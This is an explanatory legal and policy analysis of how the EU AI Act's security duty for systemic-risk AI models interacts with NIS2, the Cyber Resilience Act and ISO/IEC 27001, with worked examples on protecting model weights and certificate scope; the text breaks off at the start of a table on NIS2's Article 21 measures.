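# How the EU AI Act's security duty for advanced AI models fits with NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and ISO security standards

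## The AI Act's security duty for advanced models and the rules around it

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. Most of the Act covers AI systems (finished applications, such as a program that sorts CVs) and classifies them by the risk they pose. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which are large trained models, like those behind chatbots, that can do many kinds of task and that other companies build into their products. Companies that develop the most capable of these models have extra duties, including keeping the model secure.

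The same companies may also be subject to two other EU security laws, NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), and many are certified to the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001. The AI Act's security duty, the two other laws and the ISO standard each protect something different.

### Which models carry the duty

The Act's full term is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", shortened here to "systemic-risk model". The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI among its examples.

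Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) in total. The European Commission's edition of *Article 51* as amended to 27 July 2026 keeps this threshold, but the Commission must adjust it when technical progress makes that necessary.

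By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per learned number in the model for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 100 billion learned numbers would therefore cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations after about 17 trillion tokens (6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵).

A provider can contest the presumption. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue in the same notification that its model lacks the presumed capabilities. If the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. Delaying security work until the Commission decides would therefore be risky.

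A "provider" is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The company can be based anywhere, and offering the model over the internet counts as placing it on the market. A company that adapts somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the adaptation takes more than a third as much computing as went into the original.

### What a thief would get

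Model weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts until the model's outputs are good enough (the Code of Practice discussed later calls them parameters). When training ends, the weights are a file. 100 billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the file and enough suitable chips can run the model.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars in computing, data and engineering. The owner spends that money to produce the model's weights, and a rival company or foreign state that copied them could skip years of work.

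Theft of a model's weights creates a different problem for the public. While the weights stay on the provider's servers, the provider can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It cannot do any of this with a stolen copy, nor can it recall the copy. A stolen model keeps its trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, but whoever holds the weights can train that tendency away. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likens a stolen model to one that its developer has published openly, except that the stolen one may come without any of the precautions a developer would take before release. Thieves also lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons for care that a known company has.

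Most of this second loss falls on people other than the owner. A company deciding what to spend on security will count its lost research and sales, but it has much less reason to count the harm to a hospital that a stranger later attacks with the stolen model. This weak incentive is the plainest argument for a legal duty. It also affects how much assurance an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate gives, because an organisation rates its own risks under that standard.

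The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case of such a theft as of December 2025. Thefts may still have happened, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the owner may never notice. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report of 4 December 2026 that placed both companies' protection of their weights at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND. A company at level 3 can keep out criminal gangs, but it cannot reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. The ratings came from two unnamed people, so the exact level should be treated with some caution.

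### The duty and its dates

Paragraph 1(d) of *Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, obliges providers of systemic-risk models to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and "the physical infrastructure of the model". The article does not define "adequate", list controls or specify which attackers the defences must withstand. It addresses only the provider, so a provider that rents its servers from a cloud company still carries the duty.

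More detail sits in recital 115. Recitals are the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law; courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties of their own. The European Commission's *Recital 115* text covers:

- the events to guard against: accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, theft, unauthorised access, cyberattacks, and circumvention of safety measures;
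- the things to secure: model weights, algorithms, servers and data sets;
- the means: operational security measures, cybersecurity policies, established technical solutions, and access controls, both digital and physical.

Part of the security duty goes beyond preventing break-ins. An employee who posts the weights online, or an engineer who leaves a storage folder open, can cause a leak without an outside attacker. Circumvention of safety measures would, on a natural reading, include users who manipulate a running model to get past its restrictions without breaking into any system.

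The recital calls for protection over the model's entire lifecycle "if appropriate". The lifecycle matters because somebody can steal the weights well before a product launch. Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, the duty applies whether the provider offers the model on its own or embeds it in an AI system or a product.

According to the Commission's FAQ, open-source models with systemic risk are not exempt from the extra duties, even though their providers publish the weights on purpose. But the recital refers to *unauthorised* releases, which suggests that a provider may still decide to publish its weights, and that the duty protects them until that decision.

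The duty began to apply on 2 August 2025, together with the rest of Chapter V. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 113* gives the original timetable, which delayed Article 101, the provision on fines for these providers, by another year. The duty became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission's AI Office, which supervises providers of general-purpose models, has had powers that the European Commission lists as ranging from requests for information to fines. Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so in December 2026 a provider may have a new model under full enforcement and an older one still in its transition period.

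The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, the Act's category for sensitive uses such as recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change Articles 51 and 55 or the date from which they apply.

### The three neighbouring regimes

NIS2, Directive (EU) 2022/2555, requires organisations in listed sectors, such as energy, health and digital infrastructure, to manage the security of the networks and information systems behind their services and to report significant incidents. National authorities supervise these organisations. An AI developer may be covered by NIS2 because of another service it runs, such as cloud computing.

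The CRA, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements". Mondaq's *Zooming in on AI* lists Wi-Fi routers, other connected devices and certain forms of software as examples. Manufacturers must, for example, protect a product against unauthorised access and ensure that it collects only the data needed for its intended use.

ISO/IEC 27001 is a voluntary international standard for information security management systems. In such a system, an organisation repeatedly identifies its security risks, chooses controls and checks whether they work. To get a certificate, the organisation decides which parts of its business the system covers and then has an outside auditor examine the system.

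| Regime | Whom or what it binds | What it protects | Against what harm | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors | Services that people and businesses depend on | Security incidents that disrupt or compromise those services | National authorities |
| CRA | Products with digital elements, through their manufacturers | Users of the products | Attacks that exploit insecure products | The manufacturer, or an outside body for some products; national market surveillance authorities |
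| ISO/IEC 27001 | Any organisation that adopts it | Information assets the organisation chooses | Loss of secrecy, accuracy or availability, as the organisation rates the risk | An accredited certification body |
| Model security duty | Providers of systemic-risk models | The public | Misuse of a stolen or leaked model | The AI Office |

The third column shows the source of much of the difficulty. A developer can run its cloud service without interruption and ship an app with no known flaws, yet store its model weights where a competent intruder could copy them. It could also hold a valid ISO/IEC 27001 certificate if the certificate covered only the customer-facing business.

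### When compliance with one rule counts for another

The AI Act and the CRA are regulations, and NIS2 is a directive. A regulation is "directly applicable in all Member States" (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, closing formula), so companies across the EU follow the same text. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve through its own law. To find out its obligations under NIS2, a company must therefore also read national law, which may be stricter than the directive.

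Words like "adequate" don't specify which technical measures are required, and EU legislators usually rely on standards to do that. A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that the standards bodies write at the Commission's request to support a particular law. Once the Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal, companies that meet it gain a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat them as complying with the law unless there is proof to the contrary. Under Article 55(2), the presumption applies only "to the extent that those standards cover those obligations", so a standard that dealt only with software would give a provider no presumption about the physical security of its data centre. Article 55 also lets providers demonstrate compliance in other ways, including through a code of practice.

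ISO/IEC 27001 has no such status for the model security duty. It is a general standard for organisations of every kind, and the Commission has not cited it in support of Article 55. A certificate is therefore only evidence that a company meets the duty. It records an accredited auditor's finding that the organisation runs a process meeting the standard. The AI Office may well find that persuasive on, for example, how quickly the company closes the accounts of departing staff, but it can still ask which systems the auditor examined and conclude that the weights were inadequately protected.

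Legislators sometimes give such evidence a stronger effect. Under Article 12 of the CRA, high-risk AI systems that meet the CRA's requirements count, on certain conditions, as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The July 2026 amendment copied this rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find. The rule covers only high-risk AI systems, and Article 55 of the AI Act contains no equivalent for models.

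Suppose a company trains a systemic-risk model, rents out cloud computing, sells a desktop app and holds an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. All four regimes may apply to it, and under each of them someone will ask how it controls access. The company would like to build one set of controls, document them once and show the same file to every authority. That depends on whether the duties duplicate or contradict one another, and whether a certificate held for one regime can be used for another.

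## What ISO/IEC 27001 and related certificates show

ISO/IEC 27001 is much older than the three EU laws. It grew out of BS 7799, a list of good security practices that the British Standards Institution published in 1995. A second part followed in 1998 and specified how an organisation should manage its security as a whole. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted the second part as ISO/IEC 27001 in October 2005. The original list became a separate standard, now called ISO/IEC 27002, which gives advice on individual *controls*, meaning measures that reduce a risk, such as locks, password rules and background checks. Auditors certify organisations against ISO/IEC 27001, not ISO/IEC 27002.

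ISO and IEC revised the standard in 2013 and again in 2022. The 2022 edition reduced the number of reference controls in Annex A from 114 to 93, mostly by merging old ones, and added 11 new controls, including one on preventing data leaks. Accredited certifiers had until 31 October 2025 to move their customers to the new edition, so any certificate to the 2013 edition should no longer be valid.

Customers did much to spread the standard. In *No Silver Bullet* (2025), a study of small and medium-sized Danish firms that sell software to other businesses, participants described some certification requirements as non-negotiable conditions of a deal. One firm had completed its ISO 27001 project and passed a compliance check but had not obtained the certificate. Price was a major barrier for several participants. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen's *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information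 Security Management System Standard* (2026) cites earlier estimates of 6 to 18 months' effort and a cost of more than €50,000. Even so, the number of certificates worldwide rose from 27,536 in 2015 to 33,290 in 2016, according to ISO survey figures in *Assessing and Improving Cybersecurity Maturity for SMEs* (2020). ISO's 2022 survey recorded more than 70,000.

Regulators have also used the standard. *Human Behaviour as an aspect of Cyber Security Assurance* (2016) reports that 51 of the 63 security requirements in a UK toolkit for health and care organisations came from the ISO 27000 family. Germany made certification compulsory for electricity grid operators, as Gabbe explained in a presentation to the energy industry. Some national laws also accept ISO/IEC 27001 as evidence under NIS2. The EU has given the certificate legal effect at least once. Under Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/573,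 on tracing tobacco products, data storage companies certified to the 2013 edition count as meeting the regulation's security standards. Article 55 of the AI Act has no such provision.

### How an organisation gets certified

1. **Scope.** The organisation decides which activities, sites and systems its management system will cover. According to Özmen and colleagues, the scope can be anything from one local office to an entire corporation. The choice is not completely free, because the organisation must consider what customers and regulators require of it and how the work inside the boundary depends on work outside it.
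2. **Risk assessment.** Within the scope, the organisation lists the ways in which information could be disclosed, altered or lost. It estimates how likely and how serious each one is, then compares the results with criteria it has set itself.
3. **Risk treatment.** It can reduce a risk with controls, avoid it by stopping the activity, share it with an insurer or accept it. Each risk has an "owner", a manager who must approve both the plan and the *residual risk*, meaning whatever risk remains after treatment.
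4. **Statement of Applicability.** The organisation compares its chosen controls with the 93 in Annex A to make sure it has overlooked nothing. It then records which controls it needs and why, whether they are in place, and why it has left out any from the annex. Annex A is a checklist for comparison, and an organisation may exclude controls that it does not need. It may not exclude any of the requirements in the standard's main clauses.
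5. **Two-stage audit.** In the first stage, an outside auditor reviews the documents and judges whether the organisation is ready. In the second, the auditor looks for evidence that the system works in practice, by testing a sample of the controls. A person at the certification body who took no part in the audit then decides whether to issue the certificate.
6. **Upkeep.** Auditors return at least once a year for a shorter surveillance audit. The certificate normally lasts three years, and the organisation must pass a recertification audit before it expires.

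Certification bodies issue certificates, not ISO. Many of these bodies are private companies that the audited organisation pays. National accreditation bodies check them against the standards ISO/IEC 17021-1 and ISO/IEC 27006-1. Özmen and colleagues counted six certification bodies that FINAS, Finland's accreditation body, had accredited for ISO/IEC 27001 by May 2025. An IEC page describes accreditation as mandatory for certification bodies, but ISO treats it as optional. Anyone who relies on a certificate should check who accredited the body that issued it.

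### A valid certificate that leaves out the training cluster

The certificate is short. DNV's *Management System Certificate* (2024) for Heimdall Power, a Norwegian company that makes monitoring equipment for power grids, gives the standard, the dates and a scope. The scope covers designing, developing, delivering, operating, marketing and supporting hardware and software for purposes such as data analysis and error detection. A customer can see from this that product development is included. The customer would need the Statement of Applicability to find out which controls the company uses, and the risk treatment plan to find out which risks it has accepted. A company does not have to publish either document.

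Suppose an AI company trains a systemic-risk model on its own computing cluster and sells access through an API, the interface through which customers' software sends requests to the model. Customers want a certificate, so the company defines the scope as "operation and support of the customer API platform". It assesses the risks to customers' prompts, account records and the platform's availability. Its own staff write all the platform's code, so it excludes the Annex A control on outsourced development and records the reason. The auditor samples the access logs, the backups and the accounts of staff who have left, and finds them in order. The company gets a valid certificate, although nobody has examined the training cluster.

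The API servers need a copy of the model weights to answer requests, so that copy is within the scope. The original weights and the earlier versions saved during training are on the cluster. Because the API depends on the cluster for every new model, the company has to take that link into account, and a good auditor will ask about it. But the auditor will mainly check whether a problem on the cluster could harm the API service, and a thief could copy the weights directly from the cluster without accessing the certified platform.

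Narrowing a certificate's scope is a familiar option. Gabbe asks in a presentation whether German utilities, which had to be certified, should take an integrated approach or reduce the scope "to the bare minimum". By contrast, Finland's electricity transmission operator, Fingrid, reports that its audit covered all its current operations.

Widening the scope would not be enough, because the company also decides how much risk it will tolerate. Suppose it includes the cluster and estimates a 2% chance each year that the weights are stolen, at a cost to itself of $300 million, for an expected loss of $6 million a year. Isolating the cluster would halve the chance of theft, saving $3 million a year, but would cost $10 million a year, so the responsible manager signs off on accepting the risk. Suppose a theft would also cause $5 billion of harm to other people. If the company counted that harm,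 its estimate of the expected loss would rise to $106 million a year, and isolation would save $53 million a year, more than five times its cost.

Both calculations could pass the audit, because the auditor checks whether the company applied its criteria consistently and whether the right person approved the result. IASME's *The reality of cyber risk* contrasts ISO 27001 with Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed scheme that IASME helps to run. Cyber Essentials prescribes the same five basic technical controls for every participant, whereas an organisation using ISO 27001 sets its own risk appetite.

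The provider must identify the legal requirements that affect its security, including Article 55, so an auditor can object if it has ignored the article altogether. But ISO/IEC 27001 gives the auditor no criterion for judging whether the provider's protection is "adequate" in the article's sense.

### Do certified companies suffer fewer breaches?

There is little direct evidence on the effects of ISO/IEC 27001 certification. Culot and colleagues (2021) reviewed 96 publications on the standard and found that only about a quarter discussed the results of certification. About half of those offered empirical support, and only three of the 96 examined the standard's impact directly.

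Researchers have more often studied share prices, because companies announce certificates publicly but tend to keep quiet about breaches. The results conflict. Özmen and colleagues summarise two studies that found no significant benefit, one of 32 US companies and one of 25 European and US companies, and a study of 111 announcements that found a positive reaction. *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, cites work by Malliouris and Simpson (2019) that found negative returns. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors cannot see inside a company's network.

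Two sources examine actual breaches. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* presents the absence of certified companies as a reason to get certified. PECB sells ISO training and certification, and its argument is also statistically weak. If one large company in thirty held a certificate and certificates had no effect, a list of twenty breached companies would still contain no certified ones about half the time. A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024. It identifies access control, operations security and supplier relations as the areas that matter most for prevention. But the sample contains only breaches, so nobody can calculate from it how much a certificate lowers the risk without also knowing how many similar organisations held certificates and avoided a breach.

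South Korea runs its own certification scheme, ISMS-P, modelled on ISO/IEC 27001 and 27002. The Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines* reported in December 2025 that 27 of 263 certified companies, about 10%, had suffered data breaches, and that none had lost its certificate. Certified companies do get breached, then, sometimes badly, as the retailer Coupang and the phone company SK Telecom were. The figure doesn't prove that the certificate is useless, because the report gives no breach rate for comparable companies without one.

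Certified companies are hard to compare with uncertified ones because the two groups also differ in other ways. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), 24% of large businesses said they adhered to ISO 27001, against 16% of medium-sized ones. Large businesses were also more likely to report that an incident had led to a bad outcome, such as a compromised account (30% against 20%). A simple comparison could therefore make the standard look harmful just because large companies attract more attacks and also adopt more standards. It could also overstate the standard's benefits. Companies whose managers already care about security may seek a certificate, and their good records would then owe more to the managers than to the certificate.

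Timing is a further problem, because a breach often prompts a company to improve its security. The same organisations were interviewed twice for the UK survey. Among those that had suffered a harmful incident before the first interview, 2.5 organisations gained a full set of five basic controls for each one that lost it. Among those with no incident, the ratio was 1.1. Incidents made no significant difference to adherence to a recognised standard, so the timing problem may be smaller for certificates than for individual controls. The survey relied on self-reporting, and organisations were not asked to show their certificates.

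Gandal and colleagues have the strongest design, although they studied controls, not certificates. They used a compulsory Israeli government survey that covered 20 security measures, and analysed the 993 firms that knew of a government security directive issued in 2017. In the raw data, firms with more controls reported more incidents. The researchers therefore used whether a firm had fully implemented the directive as an instrumental variable, a factor that should affect incidents only through the number of controls a firm has.

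The 384 firms that had fully implemented it averaged 15.8 controls, and 42% had handled an attack in the previous 12 months. The other 609 averaged 14.7 controls, and 49% had handled one. As a crude comparison, 1.1 extra controls went with a 7-point drop in the share of firms attacked, or about 6 points per control. The full model also accounts for size, industry and other features that attract attackers. In that model, adopting six basic controls, including two-factor authentication and prompt updates, cut the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for large, high-revenue firms that used e-commerce and cloud services.

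This large effect depends on an assumption that may not hold. The researchers read full implementation as a sign that a firm was vigilant. A vigilant firm probably also configures its systems carefully and trains its staff well, and the calculation would credit those benefits to the number of controls. The survey counted both successful attacks and attempts that a firm had to deal with. On balance, the study is good evidence that ordinary controls reduce ordinary incidents. Extending that finding to certificates would require evidence that certification leads companies to adopt controls they would otherwise have skipped. The only study of technical effects that the researchers cite, Toftegaard's work on Norwegian grid operators, had mixed results.

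*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviews 18 studies, 11 of them from industry, and concludes that how a company implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has the control. For example, a study of Microsoft accounts found that multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, cut the risk of compromise by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across whole organisations, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims. The review suggests that companies may roll it out unevenly, or that Marsh's clients face more capable attackers. Both possibilities matter for model weights, because a thief could need only one neglected administrator account, and the attackers most interested in a frontier model will include some of the most capable.

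Korean regulators have already acted on the gap between documents and practice. The law firm Shin & Kim describes reforms announced in April 2026 that add on-site checks, live demonstrations and penetration tests, in which hired specialists try to break in. Data centre operators and telecoms companies will face the strictest of three tiers. The authorities can also withdraw certificates more readily. *ISMS-P Certification to Be Revoked for Repeated or Major Personal Data Breaches*, in The Asia Business Daily, gives a leak affecting more than 10 million people as an example of a violation that could lead to withdrawal.

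### What defenders of certification can reply

A certificate still has value even though the evidence that certified companies have fewer breaches is weak, because the realistic alternative is often a supplier's own description of its security. A bank with 300 software suppliers cannot inspect them all. If they are certified, each has had to meet the same main clauses and account for the same 93 controls, and the bank can ask all of them for the same documents. A shared vocabulary also makes it much easier to ask about a particular weakness.

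Certification also imposes a routine. Somebody has to list the risks, a named manager has to accept the ones that remain, and an auditor comes back every year. Fingrid's chief information officer valued the standard because it addresses the administrative side of security, which firewalls and antivirus software do not cover. One charity in the UK government survey linked its certificates to specific habits, such as installing urgent updates within 14 days. Both organisations chose certification and have reason to speak well of it, but the routine plausibly helps, because a yearly audit can catch forgotten user accounts and missed updates.

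An outside audit also makes lying harder. A company can claim to review access rights every quarter with little risk, but a certified one may have to produce the records. Certification takes months of work, so a company without functioning security management will find it hard to fake. Özmen and colleagues therefore treat the certificate partly as a signal to outsiders and partly as a reflection of real organisational ability. They examined the websites of 97 Finnish technology firms, 35 of which held a certificate.

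These replies are convincing for everyday security, where the owner of the information bears most of the loss and most attackers are opportunists, but weaker for the model security duty, where much of the harm falls on others. A certificate could still save the AI Office work if the provider also handed over its full scope, the Statement of Applicability, the risk assessment entries on model weights, and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk.

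### SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001

Customers, particularly American ones, often ask for a SOC 2 report instead of an ISO certificate, or for both. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants publishes the SOC 2 criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines a company's system against them and gives an opinion. Every report covers security, and the company can add availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of processing.

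A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the accountants' tests and any failures they found. It gives far more detail than an ISO certificate, though companies usually share it only under a confidentiality agreement. The company still writes the description of the system and chooses the controls meant to satisfy the criteria, so it can leave out a training cluster as easily as under ISO/IEC 27001. The criteria also do not require the accountants to find out whether a skilled intruder could get past the controls.

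ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the management-system approach to AI. An organisation that develops or uses AI sets policies, assigns responsibilities, manages its training data and assesses how its AI systems could affect individuals and society. An accredited body can certify the management system, much as for ISO/IEC 27001. The required impact assessment covers harm to outsiders, which a company can easily overlook when it assesses its own security risks. But security is only one of many subjects in the standard, which sets no minimum level of protection for model weights. An auditor could confirm that a company has properly assessed its chatbot's effects on users without testing who can log in to the servers where the weights are stored.

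## NIS2 from 2022: Whether it covers AI developers and what it asks of them

With some exceptions, NIS2, or *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), applies to every medium-sized or large organisation that provides a listed type of service in the EU. It replaced the EU's first cybersecurity directive, from 2016, which had let each member state identify the companies it applied to, with widely varying results. A company can choose whether to seek an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate and which parts of its business to include, but it has neither choice under NIS2.

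NIS2's lists of covered organisations include electricity suppliers, healthcare providers, couriers and cloud companies, but not developers of AI models. An AI developer therefore falls under NIS2 only if one of its activities fits a listed type. If it does, Article 21 matters for the security of its model weights, because it covers the systems that organisations use "for their operations or for the provision of their services". That wording is broad enough to include a training cluster that customers never use.

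### Size, type and place

Most developers of systemic-risk models easily meet the size test. A company is at least medium-sized if it has 50 or more staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Companies normally have to count their group's staff and revenue, so a 20-person subsidiary of a large AI lab would usually count as large. Member states may make an exception for a subsidiary whose systems and services are independent of the group's.

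The type of service also determines how closely authorities supervise a company. Annex I lists sectors of high criticality, including digital infrastructure, and Annex II lists other critical sectors. Large companies in Annex I sectors are "essential entities". Medium-sized companies in Annex I sectors, and medium-sized or large companies in Annex II sectors, are normally "important entities". Both groups have the same basic security duties, but authorities can inspect an essential entity at any time, whereas they act against an important entity only after some sign that it has broken the rules.

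The listed service does not have to be the company's main business. The annexes exclude companies that handle drinking water or waste only as a side activity, but they contain no such exclusion for cloud computing or search engines.

Most organisations answer to the authority of the EU country where they are established. Providers of cloud, data centre and managed services and of search engines answer only to the country of their "main establishment", where they take most of their cybersecurity decisions. If they take those decisions outside the EU, their main establishment is where they carry out security operations in the EU or, failing that, the EU establishment with the most employees. The location of their servers does not determine which country is responsible. A provider with no establishment in the EU must appoint a representative there.

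### Does a chatbot count as a search engine?

NIS2 would most clearly apply to an AI developer through the Annex II entry for online search engines. The directive uses the definition of a search engine from a 2019 regulation on online platforms. Under that definition, a search engine lets users search, in principle, all websites with a query on any subject, and returns results "in any format".

Those last words matter for chatbots. *OpenAI's cybersecurity is probably regulated by NIS*, a post by a self-described non-lawyer about the older rules as they applied in the UK, used a definition that required a search engine to return links. It argued that ChatGPT met even that definition because it searched the web on request and listed its sources.

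The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and other intermediaries, defines an online search engine in almost the same way as NIS2. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", a DSA class for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it can respond to users' prompts, including by searching the web, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

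Lawyers had disagreed about whether a service that writes an answer instead of listing pages is a search engine. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that it is, because the law should look at what the service does for its users. *Between Search and Platform* (2026), by two specialists at the think tank The Future Society, described ChatGPT as a mixture of search engine and platform. In Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, as Grok is.

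ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million users in the EU, but *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine consider it unsettled whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately. A decision under the DSA also does not bind the national authorities that enforce NIS2. Still, the two laws define search engines so similarly that a company would struggle to argue that its chatbot is a search engine under one and not the other. OpenAI would find this especially hard, because it has treated ChatGPT as a search engine in its own DSA reports since 2024.

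A product update can therefore bring a developer under NIS2. The post on the older rules left out Anthropic's Claude because it could not browse the web at the time, but Claude has since gained web search.

### Is a model API a cloud service?

Cloud computing is in Annex I, so a large AI developer that provides it is an essential entity. *When is a cloud also legally a cloud?*, from BvD, the German association of data protection officers, breaks the definition in Article 6 into six conditions, all of which a service must meet. It must be a digital service that customers can manage on demand and that gives them broad remote access. It must also draw on a pool of computing resources that is scalable, elastic and shared.

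Five of the six conditions look easy to meet for a developer that sells access to its model through an API and charges by the amount of text processed. Such a service is digital and remote. The developer can add and remove servers as demand changes, and thousands of customers can share the machines while their requests stay separate.

Management on demand is the difficult part of the cloud service definition to apply to a model API. Recital 33 of NIS2 describes it as a customer's ability to obtain computing capacity, such as server time, without human involvement from the provider. An API arguably meets this test because each request uses server time automatically, without approval from the developer's staff. The recital also counts applications and software as computing resources, and recital 34 states that new kinds of cloud service are expected to appear. The argument against is that a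 customer who asks a model to summarise a contract is buying an answer and manages no computing resources. Also, if every online service with elastic servers were a cloud service, NIS2 would hardly need separate entries for search engines, marketplaces and social networks.

A typical business API probably qualifies, because the directive expressly includes software as a service. The case is stronger if customers can also reserve capacity, store files, or train and host their own versions of a model. It is weaker for a consumer chatbot with a fixed subscription. A developer that must approve each request for more capacity can also argue that it does not qualify, since BvD considers the condition unmet when the provider makes that decision.

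### Data centres, managed services and research

A company that rents out data centre space or equipment provides a data centre service. Recital 35 excludes data centres that a company owns and operates for its own purposes, so a private training cluster does not bring a lab under NIS2. But the exclusion applies to a single legal entity. The law firm Hogan Lovells warns that there is no "group privilege", so a subsidiary that runs data centres for other companies in its group is likely to be covered. Two labs with identical clusters could therefore have different obligations if one of them holds its servers in a separate company.

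A managed service provider installs, runs or maintains other organisations' IT systems, on site or remotely. A developer that only sells access to a model does not qualify. One whose engineers install a model in a bank's data centre and keep it running probably does. A developer whose AI agents administer customers' servers may also qualify, because the definition does not require a person to do the work.

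The Annex II entry for research organisations is the only one that could cover model development itself. It applies to an organisation whose "primary goal" is to conduct applied research or experimental development for commercial use. A lab with 80 researchers and no product yet could well meet this definition. An established developer with millions of paying users has a good argument that it doesn't, because its main goal is now to sell a service. Carmakers fall outside the definition for the same reason, even though they spend heavily on research.

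Official guidance has mostly addressed how organisations already under NIS2 should handle AI, rather than whether developing AI brings an organisation under NIS2. *Interplay between the AI Act and the EU digital legislative framework* (Graux, Garstka and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, concludes that organisations already under NIS2 must meet the duties of both NIS2 and the AI Act when they develop or use AI. It identifies the most overlap in incident reporting and supply chains, but its summary does not treat AI development as a reason for NIS2 to apply. The scope chapter of *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) NIS2 in Belgium*, from the CCB, the national cybersecurity authority, has headings on solar panels, pharmacies and supermarkets but none on AI developers.

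### Three companies

Suppose a US lab has 3,000 employees in California and a subsidiary with 60 in Dublin, which sells Europeans a chatbot with web search and an API. The subsidiary counts as a large company because of its parent's size. The chatbot makes it a search engine provider, and if the API is a cloud service, the subsidiary is also an essential entity. The lab's security chief works in California, so its main establishment in the EU depends on where it runs security operations there or, if that doesn't settle the question, where it has the most employees. If Dublin is the only European office, Ireland is responsible either way. If the subsidiary also had a branch of 120 people in Munich and no security operations in the EU, Germany would be responsible instead.

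NIS2 places its duties on a particular legal entity, so how they apply to the model weights on the parent's cluster in Texas depends on which company that is. If it is the Irish subsidiary, it must consider the security of the parent as its supplier, but the Irish authority has no direct power over the cluster. The authority could instead treat the parent as the service provider, established in the EU through its subsidiary, and the duties would then extend to the parent's own systems. Recital 114 leaves room for this reading because the legal form of an establishment is not decisive. The AI Act's model security duty avoids this problem because it binds the model's provider wherever the provider keeps the weights.

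A French developer with 80 staff that is still training its first model may be a research organisation, which would make it an important entity supervised by France. If two years later it has 300 staff and sells API access to businesses, it is probably a cloud provider and an essential entity. If it instead only published its weights for download, it might no longer fit any NIS2 category, but the AI Act's model security duty would still apply if the model posed systemic risk.

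A cloud company that also trains models is the simplest case. If it is large, its cloud business makes it an essential entity. Article 21 covers the systems it uses for its operations, including its training cluster. Moving the AI work to a separate subsidiary would change the result, because the scope test would then apply to that subsidiary on its own.

### National laws in Ireland and France

These outcomes depend on the national laws that put NIS2 into effect. Member states had to adopt them by 17 October 2024 and apply them from the following day. Many missed the deadline. Portugal's law took effect only on 3 April 2026 (Galvão, Coelho and Campos, 2026, *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation*).

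Ireland and France both missed the deadline for putting NIS2 into national law. The Irish government published an outline of a National Cyber Security Bill in August 2024, and the French Senate passed a bill in March 2025. The Commission formally warned both countries and 17 other member states in May 2025, but neither Ireland nor France had a law in force at the end of 2025. A developer based in either country should check whether the national act has since taken effect, and from what date.

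### The ten measures and the board's responsibility

Article 21 requires an organisation to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to its systems. Theft of model weights fits the directive's definition of an incident, which includes any event that compromises the confidentiality of stored data. The article lists ten minimum measures, and the right-hand column below shows how a company that holds model weights might apply each one.

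| Measure in Article 21(2) | Possible application to model weights |
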